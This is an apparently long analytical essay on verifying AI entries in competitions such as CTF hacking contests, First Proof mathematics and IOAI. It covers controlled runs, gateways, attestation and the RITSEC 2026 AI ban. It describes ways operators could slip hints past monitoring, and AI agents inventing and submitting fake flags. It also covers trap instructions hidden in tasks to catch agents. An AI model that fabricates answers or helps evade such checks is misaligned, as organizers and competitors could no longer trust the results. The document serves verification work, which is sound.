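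The company that operates the model could provide a better check on missing runs. Its servers receive every request, so its records, which the entrant can't edit, could show how many runs an account made, when they took place and what text the model received. An entrant like 0ca, who used commercial models, could in principle ask the companies to confirm what was typed.

Provider records have limits too. They may not show whether a person or a program wrote a message, and they could miss an entrant's use of a second account or an open model run at home. They also conflict with First Proof's precaution against leaks, because a provider that retains no data has no record to check afterwards. At the IMO, the companies were testing their own models, so provider records of Google's entry, for example, would come from the entrant itself.

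### Asking questions and running it again

Organizers can also question an entrant after the event, as CODEGATE's did in 2016 when they asked to see LC↯BC's exploit. A human player's explanation is decent evidence that they found the answer themselves, because someone who copied an answer often can't explain it. An explanation is much weaker evidence for an AI system, because a capable model can explain a proof that a person gave it, and a person can explain a solution that a model found.

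A better test is to give the agent a variant of the task. For example, if an agent broke an RSA key that shared a prime with another key, the organizers could give it a new task with a related weakness and watch it work. Success would show that the agent has the skill, but it wouldn't prove that nobody helped the first time. A single failure would show very little, because an agent's performance varies between attempts.

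The most direct check is to run the submitted code again, but it has the same problem. CSAW requires autonomous teams to submit their complete code, so its organizers can do this at least while the model a team used is still available. Suppose an agent honestly solved a task on which it succeeds 30% of the time. The chance that it fails all of five reruns is 17% (0.7⁵), and the chance that it fails all of ten is about 3%. Organizers who disqualified teams for failing a single rerun would mostly be disqualifying them for bad luck on hard tasks.

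It is fairer to rerun the agent on every task, including those it failed, and compare the totals. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks and solves ten at the event. On a second run, it should again solve about ten, but only about five of them will be the same. Someone who reran only the original ten would see about half the solves disappear and might wrongly suspect cheating, because they would miss the five or so new solves that keep the total about the same.

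Before any rerun, a reviewer has to read the prompts and notes in the submitted code, because a hint that someone added during the event will help the agent just as much again. The reviewer also has to block web access to published solutions. Even then, a successful rerun is evidence only of what the system can do now without its owner's help. For most people who want to know how capable an AI system is, that is more useful than a perfect record of the event, but the organizers have to run the system themselves.

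## Runs that the organizer controls or can repeat

First Proof, which tests AI on unpublished research mathematics, initially relied on trust. In February 2026 anyone could try its ten problems at home and post the results. The organizers had no funding and no formal grading, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, and they sometimes couldn't separate the AI's work from that of the mathematicians steering it. AI companies' internal efforts did far better in that round than their public models, Scientific American reports, so the most impressive results were also the hardest for outsiders to check.

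The organizers ran every system themselves for the second batch of problems. Abouzaid and colleagues say this was necessary for "total clarity about prompts and human interaction". They describe the autonomy of the February entries as "not verified" and that of the second batch as "near-guaranteed". A third batch followed in October.

| | First batch, February 2026 | Second batch, May–June 2026 | Third batch, October 2026 |
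|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | Entrants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Which systems could enter | Any | Those using public models | Those using public models |
| Who judged the proofs | Mathematicians, informally online | About 30 referees | About 30 referees |
| Systems officially tested | None | 4 | 5 |
| Best score | No official score | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

ProofCouncil, the harness from the team led by ETH Zurich, got the best score in both official rounds. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey with nine authors who worked on a rival entry, warns against pooling the two rounds, because both the problems and the scoring changed. The size of ProofCouncil's improvement is also unclear. First Proof (2026) announced that it had answered two more problems correctly than before, but the published totals are six and nine, a difference of three. The organizers may have recounted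 the earlier round under a different standard.

Running every entrant's system takes money and staff, and it excludes companies that won't hand over a model. Organizers who can't do this have weaker options.

### An observer at the entrant's site

An organizer can send an observer to sit with the entrant's staff. If the observer watches the operator from the moment the tasks appear until the last submission, and the operator types nothing, nobody at that desk gave the agent a hint.

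But the model usually runs somewhere else, so a colleague in another building could edit a file that the agent reads, or start 20 copies of the agent and forward the best answer. To rule this out, the observer would need to see what reaches the company's servers and which jobs are running there, and know enough to interpret it.

Supervision suits olympiads better than weekend hacking contests, partly because the hacking contests run for so many hours. Petrov and Volkov count six AI teams in the 48-hour AI vs. Humans contest, so keeping one observer with each team throughout would have taken 36 eight-hour shifts.

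In 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems in the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a contest for university teams. The best human team solved 11. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, who wrote that the system chose which answers to submit. It got 11 problems right on the first attempt and the hardest on the ninth. A judging server can count attempts, but someone has to watch the run or read its records to confirm that no employee chose the answers. Outsiders couldn't check this by rerunning the system, because part of it was an experimental model.

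### A gateway between the agent and the contest

A gateway is a server run by the organizer that entrants must send some or all of their traffic through. It gives the organizer a record that entrants can't edit.

In the simplest kind of controlled run, the organizer handles only the submissions. The Decoder reports that AI entrants in the online AI track of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics had the same five-hour limit and 50-submission cap as the students. A server can enforce both limits.

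The AI track at IOAI, the artificial intelligence olympiad, had a more elaborate arrangement. Its tasks required code that trains a machine-learning model. Under IOAI's rules, the process worked like this:

1. Entrants received three tasks on each of two days, at the start of the matching student round, and had six hours to solve them.
2. Each entrant ran its own AI system on its own hardware. IOAI supplied the short prompt that started the system, and people could do little else during the run.
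3. The system submitted its code to Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, using credentials issued by IOAI. It could submit up to 50 times per task.
4. Kaggle ran every entrant's code on the same kind of hardware and scored it.
5. The entrant declared its tools, and the system wrote a short report on each problem.

The fixed scoring shows what score a piece of code earned, and the credentials show that whoever submitted it had access to the entrant's account. Neither shows whether an AI wrote the code, because an employee with the same credentials could submit a program written by a person and Kaggle would receive the same kind of file.

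If the agent's calls to its model also pass through a gateway, the organizer can see each prompt and reply. A hint typed by a person would then appear in the record, but it might be hard to recognize. When an agent runs a decryption script on the entrant's computer, for example, the harness sends the output back to the model. If the output contains a flag, it reaches the gateway from the entrant's side, just as it would if a person had typed it. The organizer could run the script to check whether it prints that flag. Doing this for every command would mean running the agent's whole computer, which is easier to do from the start.

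### Code on the organizer's machine

Machine-only hacking contests are older than today's agents. In the 2016 final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, held by the US military research agency DARPA, seven systems attacked one another's software and repaired their own. DARPA later ran the AI Cyber Challenge. Petrov and Volkov mention it as the only similar earlier contest they knew of, although it concentrated on defense.

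First Proof applied the same idea to mathematics. For its second batch of problems, each team gave a complete program to the organizers, who rented a fresh cloud computer for each one, copied the program and the ten problems onto it, and started the run. Only the operator at First Proof could connect to the machine from outside. When the program finished, or after 24 hours, the organizers collected the solutions and logs and shut the machine down.

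An entrant in this position can't type a hint into the machine, edit the log, or run the program 20 times and submit the best result. Abouzaid and colleagues were right to write "near-guaranteed" rather than "guaranteed", because the machine could send requests to the internet. An entrant could send advice to its harness by editing a web page that the harness fetches. First Proof publishes the code of the harnesses, so anyone who suspects this can look for the page's address.

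First Proof controlled the computer that sent the problems to OpenAI, but it couldn't see what happened to them there. Entrants also supplied the access keys, so a provider could in principle have recognized which requests belonged to the test and sent them to a stronger model, or even to a person. Nothing suggests that any provider did. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Humanize, a harness built on the downloadable model Kimi K3, as "self-served". If this means that the team hosted the model itself, the organizers' computer was sending the problems to the entrant's servers, which raises a similar concern. It hardly matters here, since Humanize solved none of the problems.

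A sealed machine, with no outside connection, would close these gaps. The ARC Prize, a competition built around unfamiliar visual puzzles, comes close. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all the winning programs are open source and can run offline. But a sealed machine can run only models that someone is willing to hand over. The winner of the prize's contest on ARC-AGI-3, its newest set of puzzles, scored 72.56%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% outside the contest with a special setup. Because the conditions differed, the comparison gives only a rough indication of how much sealing the machine lowers scores.

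Even in a sealed run, the submitted code could contain answers that its author obtained beforehand. Organizers therefore need to keep the tasks secret until they have the code, and someone should read it. Stanford's AI Measurement Science group does both in *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, where entrants write programs that predict whether an AI system answered a question correctly. The platform tests the programs on data it has never released, the organizers review the top entries by hand, and the ten best teams must publish their code.

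### What a controlled run measures

A controlled run can accurately record a system performing below its best. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the organizers' standard harness, which let it keep notes as it went. With an adapter that preserved its internal reasoning between requests, the same model scored 99.9%, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. Neither run involved cheating, and the lower score was accurate for the standard harness, but publishing only that score would have greatly understated the model's ability.

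First Proof reduces this risk by letting teams bring their own harnesses, but a harness can also lower the score. In the third batch, GPT-6 Astra passed seven problems when the organizers gave it only a prompt. MerLean, a harness that used Astra and another OpenAI model, passed four. ProofCouncil, which combined Astra with models from Anthropic and Google, passed nine. Organizers can see such differences when they also test the model without a harness.

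Under strict control, a system can also lose points because of technical failures. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for Problem 6 in the second batch. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that requests to OpenAI's servers repeatedly timed out and the system never recovered. In an ordinary contest, someone would probably have restarted it. Six out of ten is the correct score for the system as it ran that day, but six out of the nine problems it submitted is also a useful figure for judging its mathematical ability.

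The largest drawback is that the newest models are missing. First Proof admitted only publicly available models, which Castelvecchi notes ruled out Google's mathematics system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI was the only large company to take part in the second batch. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who runs informal tests, told Castelvecchi that he would have liked to see the companies' internal models included, to find out where the frontier was. First Proof's scores give only a reliable minimum for what AI could do at the time, and the February results suggest that the frontier may have been well above it.

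### Running it again

If a model is public, outsiders don't have to rely on the organizer's run either. They can repeat it.

Under IOAI's rules, a model can win an award only if the public can download or call it and the jury can repeat its result. Private models can enter, but they get a percentile score for reference and no medal. This is a good compromise because it lets the newest models take part while still showing outsiders which results they have reason to trust.

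Rerunning the submitted code confirms the score, but a training program written by an employee would also pass that check. To test whether the AI wrote the program, the jury has to give the AI system the original task and let it start from nothing.

IOAI's web page *AI Model Track* describes a different procedure, in which entrants who want a medal submit confidential traces of both sessions for jury members to read. These traces come from the entrant and have the weaknesses of any log. After seeing their scores, entrants have 48 hours to choose between verification and appearing on the leaderboard under a pseudonym, but they can't withdraw. A company can therefore hide its name after a bad result, but the result stays on the leaderboard, which is better than letting it disappear.

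The schedule in the rules implied that IOAI would publish its verified rankings and final report by about 20 September. IOAI appears not to have published the report by early December, so it is unclear which procedure the jury used or how many entries passed.

Some systems are cheap to rerun. The plain model GPT-6 Astra attempted all ten problems in First Proof's third batch for $36, while ProofCouncil's attempt cost $1,888. For the price of one ProofCouncil run, the organizers could have tested GPT-6 Astra about 50 times.

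A few of those runs could go through an ordinary customer account that the provider doesn't associate with the contest, to test whether the entrant gets extra help on the provider's servers. Suppose an entrant scored seven out of ten with extra help tied to its special key, while the public model had a 40% chance of solving each problem. A single run from the ordinary account would score seven or more only about 5% of the time, so a repeat would probably expose the difference.

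The repeat should happen before the solutions go online, or the tester has to block access to them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test of proof checking from the second batch, blocked First Proof's website and the code repository GitHub, and then audited which sites its agents had visited. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz tried the second batch's problems with web access turned off. Repeating a run in mathematics also means repeating the grading. Ansatz's scores aren't comparable with the official ones, because a model judged its proofs, whereas expert referees had judged the official entries.

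### Proving what ran without handing it over

None of this helps with a model that a company refuses to release or lend. Attestation might help, because it is a way to prove that a particular program ran on a computer that the organizer doesn't control. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met at a workshop on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) lists protected hardware, zero-knowledge proofs and repeated computation among the approaches they discussed.

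With protected hardware, an attested contest run could work as follows:

1. The entrant registers its program P by giving the organizer a hash of it, H(P), before the tasks come out.
2. The organizer sends the task x and a random number r.
3. The entrant's processor loads P into a protected area of memory, which the computer's owner can't read or change, and runs it to produce the answer y.
4. The processor signs the combination of H(P), r and H(y) with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
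5. The organizer checks the signature and confirms that H(P) matches the registered program.

The random number stops the entrant from reusing an old signature. The organizer never sees the program or the model, but has to trust the chip's manufacturer. With a zero-knowledge proof, the organizer could rely on mathematics instead of the manufacturer, but for a large model the proof would take far more computing than the run itself.

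Suppose a company registers an agent that works on a proof and checks a file of notes every ten minutes. A mathematician adds "Try induction on the number of vertices" to the file. The agent reads the line and finds the proof. The processor then signs a true statement that the registered program produced this answer.

The program's answer y depends on the task x and on everything else it read during the run, u, so y = P(x, u). The signature covers P and y but doesn't reveal u. In the extreme case, P could be a program that copies whatever someone types, and the attestation would still be valid even though the AI had done nothing.

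To exclude the mathematician, the organizer has to know every way that information can enter the program and either block or record each one. For a mathematics problem, u can be empty. A hacking task needs replies from the target server, but the organizer runs that server and can record them. Web search is much harder to allow, because someone could put the hint on a web page.

The company could also run the program 20 times with the same random number r and submit the best answer. One remedy is to make the program take all its random choices from r, so that every run gives the same result. With that change, and with no unrecorded inputs, an attested run would establish roughly what First Proof establishes by running the code itself. The main reason to want attested runs is that they could do this for an unreleased model.

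### Witnesses inside AI companies

People may be able to fill this gap sooner than hardware can. In autumn 2026 the leading companies began to give outside evaluators much closer access to unreleased models. In September OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partners and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Anthropic followed in October with *An update on independent evaluators*, which announced employee-like access for six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In November OpenAI named METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

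The companies set up these arrangements to assess safety, so a contest organizer would have to negotiate their use in a competition. The organizer could then send the tasks to an evaluator, who would start the run, check the company's servers for other attempts, and report every prompt that reached the model. An evaluator who already knows the company's systems would also be much harder to mislead than an observer who arrives on the morning of the contest.

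Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a dangerous flaw, but with a contest result it could mean that a company announces a gold medal in July and readers learn in October that an employee chose the answers. The organizer could avoid this by agreeing with the company beforehand that the witness's statement will be published with the score, whether the score is good or bad.

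An evaluator also depends on the company for continued access, so it may hesitate to embarrass the company over a mathematics contest. Having two witnesses from different organizations would help a little.

### Who checks the organizer

Readers have to trust an organizer more when it controls more of the competition. Palisade organized AI vs. Humans and ran two of the seven agents in it. It had also used one of them to set the difficulty, and its choice of offline tasks suited its harnesses. Hack The Box supplied the tasks and collaborated on the event, so Palisade wasn't grading its own agents. Still, Palisade would have done better to list its agents separately, as reference results outside the competition.

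Entrants have a more formal role at IOAI. Each participating organization may nominate one member of the AI track's jury, subject to approval. The olympiad's international jury also sits on it, and the organizers make the binding decisions. A company's nominee could still help decide whether a rival's result counts, or see the rival's confidential traces. The published rules don't require nominees to stand aside in such cases, though that requirement would be easy to add. Entrants can also have financial ties to the organizers. Most organizations can enter one model free and pay €25,000 for each additional one, while sponsors can enter two free.

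First Proof has also received donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose systems it tests. It says the donations come without conditions and don't pay its editorial board. People who wrote problems for the second batch had to promise not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026. The referees didn't know which system had written which proof, because the organizers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger.

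First Proof publishes the problems, the AI systems' solutions, the referees' reports and the logs, so outsiders can check much of this. A reader who suspects that the referees favored a sponsor can read a rejected proof and the referees' reasons, although checking research mathematics may take an expert several days.

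## Undeclared AI entries and events that ban them

An undeclared AI entry is an account presented as human for which AI solves all or most of the tasks. Observers, gateways and controlled runs can only check entrants who admit that they are testing an AI, so nobody verifies how an undeclared account got its answers. Its score is then counted among the human scores that declared AI systems are compared with.

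A team is running an undeclared AI entry if it passes as human while an AI agent solves most of its tasks. For example, the team might give the agent the task files and copy out the flags it finds. A company that tests a model through an ordinary account is also running an undeclared AI entry, although it probably wants to measure the model more than to win the prize. A player who asks a chatbot to explain a type of attack, then finds the flaw and exploits it herself, is using the chatbot much like a textbook. Her entry is still a human one, though some contests forbid even that use.

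An undeclared AI entry doesn't necessarily break a rule. In *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues describe asking the organizers of a beginners' university contest about their AI policy. The organizers replied that they didn't need one because language models weren't much help. The researchers then built an agent that downloaded every task, started a separate solver for each, and solved 20 of them in under ten minutes.

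### The ban at RITSEC 2026

RITSEC, a student security club at the Rochester Institute of Technology, held its online contest from 3 to 5 April 2026. The fullest account comes from sylvie (2026), who was in charge of the tasks and wrote 12 of the 36. After the qualifier for another contest, DiceCTF, a few weeks earlier, many players were convinced that no team could place well without AI. RITSEC's organizers decided to ban AI and enforce the ban strictly.

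The rule forbade "using AI/LLMs to autonomously solve challenges". According to sylvie, players could ask a model to explain a concept, but could not give it a task's files or anything derived from them. That is stricter than the rule's wording. A player who pasted in one function, asked what it did and then solved the task would have broken the rule as the organizers meant it, though few people would call that solving a task autonomously. Some of the disqualified teams said they hadn't read the rules. Others may have read them and interpreted them differently.

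To find AI users, sylvie designed several tasks that would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes and an AI almost no time. One hid an emulator, a program that imitates a processor, in the styling code of a web page. Players had to recognize the emulator, extract the program it was running, work out what that program did, and solve the resulting equations. Many teams seemed to do this within ten minutes. Another task used the trick with repeating remainders described earlier. The organizers timed each team from when it submitted the welcome flag. Hoarding flags was against the rules, so teams couldn't excuse several quick submissions by saying they had saved the flags up. The organizers looked more closely at fast solves but disqualified nobody for speed alone.

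They also asked the teams they suspected to explain their solutions. Teams that had done the work usually explained it eagerly and had opinions about the task. Most of the suspected teams instead sent immaculately formatted documents, along with scripts that still contained the status messages AI models often add.

The clearest sign of AI use was an invented flag, which a model guesses when stuck and a player submits without checking. The abstract of *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You*, a 2025 DEF CON talk by an Anthropic researcher, mentions Claude "making up flags for PlaidCTF when stuck". Most of RITSEC's disqualifications resulted from invented flags. In these cases the organizers disqualified the team and asked questions only if it appealed.

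Macaulay and colleagues praise RITSEC for not treating any single sign as decisive, but sylvie's first-hand account contradicts this. An invented flag was enough, and so was an explanation that AI had blatantly written. Each sign can mislead:

| Sign | How an honest team could show it | How an AI entry could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast solve | A player already knows the trick | Wait before submitting |
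| Explanation written by AI | A player solves the task, then asks AI to write it up, perhaps because their English is poor | Have a person study the solution and explain it |
| Invented flag | A player makes a guess based on the theme | Check that the flag came from the task before submitting it |

An invented flag is also stronger evidence of AI use on the task it was submitted for than on the team's other tasks. A team might solve ten tasks by hand, get stuck on the eleventh and submit a chatbot's guess. That would break RITSEC's rule if the player gave the chatbot the files, but it wouldn't make the team an undeclared AI entry.

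The organizers of RITSEC 2026 considered hiding instructions in the tasks to confuse AI models, but sylvie says they decided against it because competent agents would ignore the instructions. However, cryptax's *CTFs and AI* lists the event as one that used this method. sylvie is the better source on the organizers' policy, but other people wrote two thirds of the tasks, and one of them may have tried it.

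Macaulay and colleagues describe a more direct trap at another event, Silly CTF. The text of one task included a flag, preceded by an instruction not to submit it and a warning that doing so would lead to a ban. This would catch an agent looking only for flags, since a person who read the warning would not submit it. The trap works well until players hear about it and tell their agents.

### What the figures leave open

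About 800 teams competed at RITSEC, and the organizers disqualified a little over 100. Of the top 50 teams in CTFtime's global ranking, 36 played and 28 were disqualified. About twenty teams appealed, and one, WombatWarfare, succeeded. It is fourth in the final results on CTFtime.

The organizers checked only some of the teams, so the ratio of one disqualification for every eight teams doesn't show how many used AI. During the event, sylvie checked the top 15 to 20 teams every few hours. Afterwards the organizers extended the check to roughly the top 50 overall, the top ten academic teams and the top five from their own institute. sylvie is confident that they would have disqualified many more teams if they had been able to check the rest.

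The final results suggest the same. Four of the remaining teams have names beginning with "codex", the name of OpenAI's coding agent. Two of those names end in ten-digit numbers that correspond to Unix timestamps (seconds since the start of 1970) for 01:24 and 02:00 UTC on 5 April, during the contest. A script probably generated the names when it registered the accounts. This is only a hint that agents were playing, because anyone can call a team "codexteam1775352294". The two teams with ten-digit numbers finished 190th and 252nd, far below the places that the organizers checked.

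The number of bans also depends on how hard organizers look. The year before BYUCTF banned 65 teams, it disqualified very few for cheating. In *We Had to Ban 65 CTF Teams*, a BYUCTF organizer wonders whether the organizers just hadn't been looking.

The organizers disqualified 28 of 36 top-ranked teams, or 78%, but this doesn't mean that 78% of elite players cheated. Strong teams tend to finish near the top, where the organizers looked hardest, and one member could get a whole team disqualified. sylvie reports that in some teams most members followed the rules while a few cheated and lied to their teammates about it. For example, if every team had ten members and each member had an independent 14% chance of breaking the rule, about 78% of the teams would include at least one cheat.

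The appeals don't give an error rate either, because some innocent teams may not have appealed, and those that did had to persuade the people who had banned them. If ten of the bans were mistakes, five of those teams appealed, and only one convinced the organizers, the published figures would be the same as if WombatWarfare had been the only mistake.

To measure the reviewers' error rate, organizers would need entries that they already knew were made with or without AI. They could recruit volunteer teams, have some solve the tasks by hand and others with AI, and mix their submissions and explanations in with the rest without telling the reviewers which were which. Organizers could then count how often reviewers accused honest teams and how many AI entries they missed. Some of the volunteers using AI would have to try to hide it, because careless ones are much easier to catch.

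### Accounts run by AI companies

According to sylvie, employees of AI companies ran two of the banned teams on their employers' behalf, "as far as I can tell", with Anthropic staff running jeanclaude and a team from Z.ai, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models, running polap/molpha.

The evidence for Z.ai's involvement is that the team identified itself when it asked the organizers to lift the ban. sylvie doesn't explain how the organizers identified Anthropic's staff, but reports that "someone relevant from Anthropic" acknowledged the complaint and said the company was adding guardrails to prevent a repeat. sylvie gives Anthropic a lot of credit for this reply, which also makes the identification more credible. Neither company appears to have published its own account, so it is unclear who approved the entries, whether the people running them had read the rules, or what Anthropic's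 guardrails are.

Anthropic wrote in its report on the contests Claude entered in 2025 that it had been "quietly entering Claude in cybersecurity competitions designed primarily for humans", including the high school contest PicoCTF. It described Claude as a legitimate entrant but didn't say whether it had told PicoCTF's organizers.

Anthropic had also entered competitions openly. On 27 and 28 March 2026, a week before RITSEC, two Anthropic research fellows fielded a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents at the Western regional finals of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (2026), qweary, who attacked the teams' networks with his own AI system, describes the Claude team as officially sanctioned, scored and ranked. At another college defense contest that year, Anthropic arranged for up to 32 agents to compete alongside ten student teams, and the agents placed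 seventh of 11, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). So the company knew how to ask for permission, and organizers were willing to give it.

Players may not know about an AI entry even when the organizers have allowed it. Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues (2026) report in *STRIATUM-CTF* that their agent won a contest at Florida State University in November 2025, beating the best student team by 215 points to 205. They call the contest "a sanctioned, opt-in event" in which their team was registered. This could mean that the organizers had approved the agent, or only that the university had authorized the contest and the team had signed up for it. Either way, the students who came second may not have known that they were competing with an AI.

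### Testing without taking a place

Evaluators have good reasons to want a real contest, which can provide new tasks, human scores and, in defense contests, live opponents. Those opponents may behave differently if they know which team is an AI.

Undeclared AI entries mostly harm organizers and players. Organizers, who are usually volunteers, have to investigate suspicious accounts. OtterSec's *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* argues that there is little point in writing a task to teach people something if players hand it to a language model and the author gets no feedback. One organizer told Macaulay and colleagues that senior players were refusing to compete unless events banned AI.

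Players can also lose places and ranking points. At RITSEC, the top two teams both had 6,472 points, but Infobahn got 97.28 CTFtime rating points for coming first and L3ak got 72.96 for coming second. If an undetected AI entry had reached the same score slightly sooner, Infobahn would have come second and lost a quarter of its rating points. At events where a task loses value as more teams solve it, the AI's solves would also lower other teams' scores.

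sylvie's demand of the companies is quite modest. It would be unreasonable, sylvie writes, to ask them not to evaluate models on the tasks while an event is running. The request is that they not submit flags and compete against people when the rules forbid it. An unranked run would satisfy this. The tester downloads the tasks when the contest opens, runs the agent, and records each answer and the time. Once the organizers or players have published the solutions, the tester checks the answers and works out from the public scoreboard where the agent would have come. Anthropic made a similar calculation to correct for Claude's late start in AI vs. Humans.

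For contests made up of separate puzzles, this keeps almost everything evaluators say they want. The tasks are still new, and the deadline and the human scores are the same. But the agent doesn't find out when a flag is wrong, so it may stop working on a task after inventing a flag, when a rejection would have made it try again. Readers also have to trust the times the tester reports, although publishing a hash of each answer during the contest would help.

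Organizers could solve both problems by offering an unranked account that checks flags without changing the point value of the tasks. They would also know how much traffic to expect on their servers. I see no similar option for attack-and-defence contests, where the AI needs live opponents and so has to take part in the event.

In those contests, organizers have to give permission. If opponents might treat an AI differently, the organizers can announce beforehand that an AI team may take part without saying which team it is.

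### Declarations, separate scoreboards and bans

Macaulay and colleagues point out that a player deciding whether to break an AI rule weighs what AI would gain them against the chance and consequences of being caught. Suppose honest play is worth 20 to a team, undetected cheating is worth 100, and being caught is worth −50. Cheating then has the higher expected value if the chance of being caught is below about 53%. RITSEC tried to raise that chance, while other organizers have tried to reduce what a team can gain by lying.

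KalmarCTF, held a week before RITSEC, gave teams that declared little use of AI a separate scoreboard with no prizes, so a team that lied could win only admiration. Three players praised the arrangement in the comments on CTFtime (2026), though their praise doesn't show that the declarations were true. Macaulay and colleagues object that a scoreboard without prizes gives teams little reason to enter, and a player they interviewed said that a human-only division at one event had attracted little interest. UMass CTF also kept its prizes for the division that allowed agents, because prizes in the other division would have rewarded people for hiding their agents, and it relied on players' honor.

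Hackfest, a large Canadian security event, had more success attracting players. It ran separate AI and no-AI contests in 2026. In *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed*, dax (2026), who leads the contest team, reports that twice as many players signed up for the no-AI contest as for the AI one. dax also reports very positive feedback and says that players in the no-AI contest no longer felt they had to use agents to keep up. The sign-ups show that many people want to compete without AI, at least at an on-site event, but they don't show how many of them followed the rules.

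The organizers occasionally had to act as "AI police", and some task designers were uncomfortable questioning teams they suspected. Players also complained that they didn't understand what counted as giving a task's "artifacts" to an AI tool. RITSEC's rule was unclear on much the same point.

LakeCTF avoids that ambiguity by banning generative AI altogether, including chatbots and code completion, with an exception for translation software. On how they will enforce the ban, the organizers write "We won't" and say they will trust the players. Cheating is riskier at the final, where ten teams competed in person, according to EPFL (2026), the Swiss university that hosts it. Players can still reach AI in a supervised room, though. Macaulay and colleagues describe a final for the UK's national team in which players used locked-down laptops that blocked copying and pasting. One competitor still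 reached an AI feature through a search page, and the organizers caught them by inspecting the network traffic.

picoCTF shows how much harder this is at a large online event. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, report that 2,978 teams took part in 2026. The logs showed automated scanning and floods of wrong flags at speeds no person could manage, and some of this behavior led to disqualifications. Several participants contacted the organizers to explain that their agents had found fake flags on websites that claimed to have the answers, and had submitted them without checking. Some contested their disqualification on the grounds that they hadn't meant to cheat, and some asked the organizers to get the websites taken down.

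Kearns and colleagues don't give the number of disqualifications, so nobody can compare picoCTF's enforcement with RITSEC's. Their timing data suggest that speed is becoming less useful as a sign of AI. The median time to the first solve of a hard task fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to five minutes in 2026, and when all the top teams are that fast, a quick solve no longer makes any one of them suspicious. They conclude that the platform can't reliably distinguish people who understand a solution from people who can only obtain one, and they expect meaningful comparisons between people to move to classrooms, clubs and local events.

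NorthSec, a contest held in May 2026, asked for a more detailed declaration. Apvrille and Cauquil report in *Chain of Thought F***s everybody* that players who got a flag with AI were supposed to say so in their feedback on that task. This relies on honesty as much as KalmarCTF's scoreboard does, but it suits the way many teams now play, with AI solving some tasks and people solving others. If enough players answer truthfully, organizers can count the human solves of each task without deciding whether a whole team is human.

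## The human competitors as a baseline

A human baseline is the human performance that testers compare an AI result with. Undeclared AI entries distort it. Even when everyone competes honestly, contest results can be a poor baseline, because organizers often don't know how many people played under a team's name, how long they worked, or how much they cared about the result.

### Which humans?

A claim that an AI beat most humans could refer to everyone who registered, the teams that solved at least one task, the teams that kept solving tasks throughout the event, professional hackers, or individuals working alone without AI. The choice of group matters because the same AI can rank near the top of everyone who registered but only around the middle among professionals.

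Neurogrid, with its separate fields of AI teams and human-only teams, shows how much the choice matters. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* gives three sizes for each field:

| | AI teams | Human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 156 | 1,337 |
| Attempted at least one task | 120 | 958 |
| Solved at least one task | 87 | 441 |

Among teams that attempted at least one task, the AI teams solved tasks at 3.2 times the human-only rate. Among teams that solved at least one, the AI rate was 27% and the human-only rate was 16%, a ratio of about 1.7. Much of the 3.2 ratio therefore comes from teams that tried and solved nothing, which made up 54% of the active human-only teams and 28% of the active AI teams. Some of those people probably lacked the necessary skills. Others may have opened one task and left, which is less likely for someone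 who has made the effort to set up an agent.

The 3.2 figure also depends on how Hack The Box averaged the results. For each task, it divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human-only teams' rate, then averaged the ratios. Suppose AI teams solve one task 40% of the time and another 5% of the time, while human-only teams solve them 20% and 1% of the time. The ratios are 2 and 5, which average 3.5, but the AI teams solve only about 2.1 times as many tasks per team. If I apply the published rates of 27% and 16% to all the teams that attempted a task, the average AI team solved about 20% of the tasks and the average human-only team about 7%, a ratio of roughly 2.7.

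The gap was smaller among the best 5% of each field, where the ratio was 1.69, though that group included only six of the 120 AI teams. The only team to finish all 36 tasks was human, and the best AI team finished 32. But there were eight times as many active human-only teams, so they had more chances to include an exceptional one. People also supervised the AI teams, so none of these ratios compares AI alone with people alone.

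### Team size, sleep and prizes

Petrov and Volkov write that the best agent at Cyber Apocalypse outperformed 90% of humans, but their ranking compares it with teams. The contest had 18,369 players in 8,129 teams, about 2.3 per team, and more than half of the teams solved nothing.

Beating a team can be much harder than beating a person. If each of five players has an independent 20% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 67%. Hack The Box reports that many of the top teams at AI vs. Humans had five members, although a team of two came second. The company's 2026 benchmark allowed teams of up to 30. In *Neurogrid CTF: Human-Only 2025*, diemoeve describes competing alone and finishing in the top four. An AI "team" can also vary in size, because its owner can run one agent or dozens.

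People also need sleep, so someone who sleeps eight hours a night has 32 working hours in a 48-hour contest, while an agent can use all 48. Cyber Apocalypse ran from a Friday to a Wednesday, so many players presumably had jobs or classes for part of it, and a low human score may reflect a lack of time. Comparing scores from such an event is a fair way to judge how much agents and people each get done while it runs, but a bad way to judge which is more skilled.

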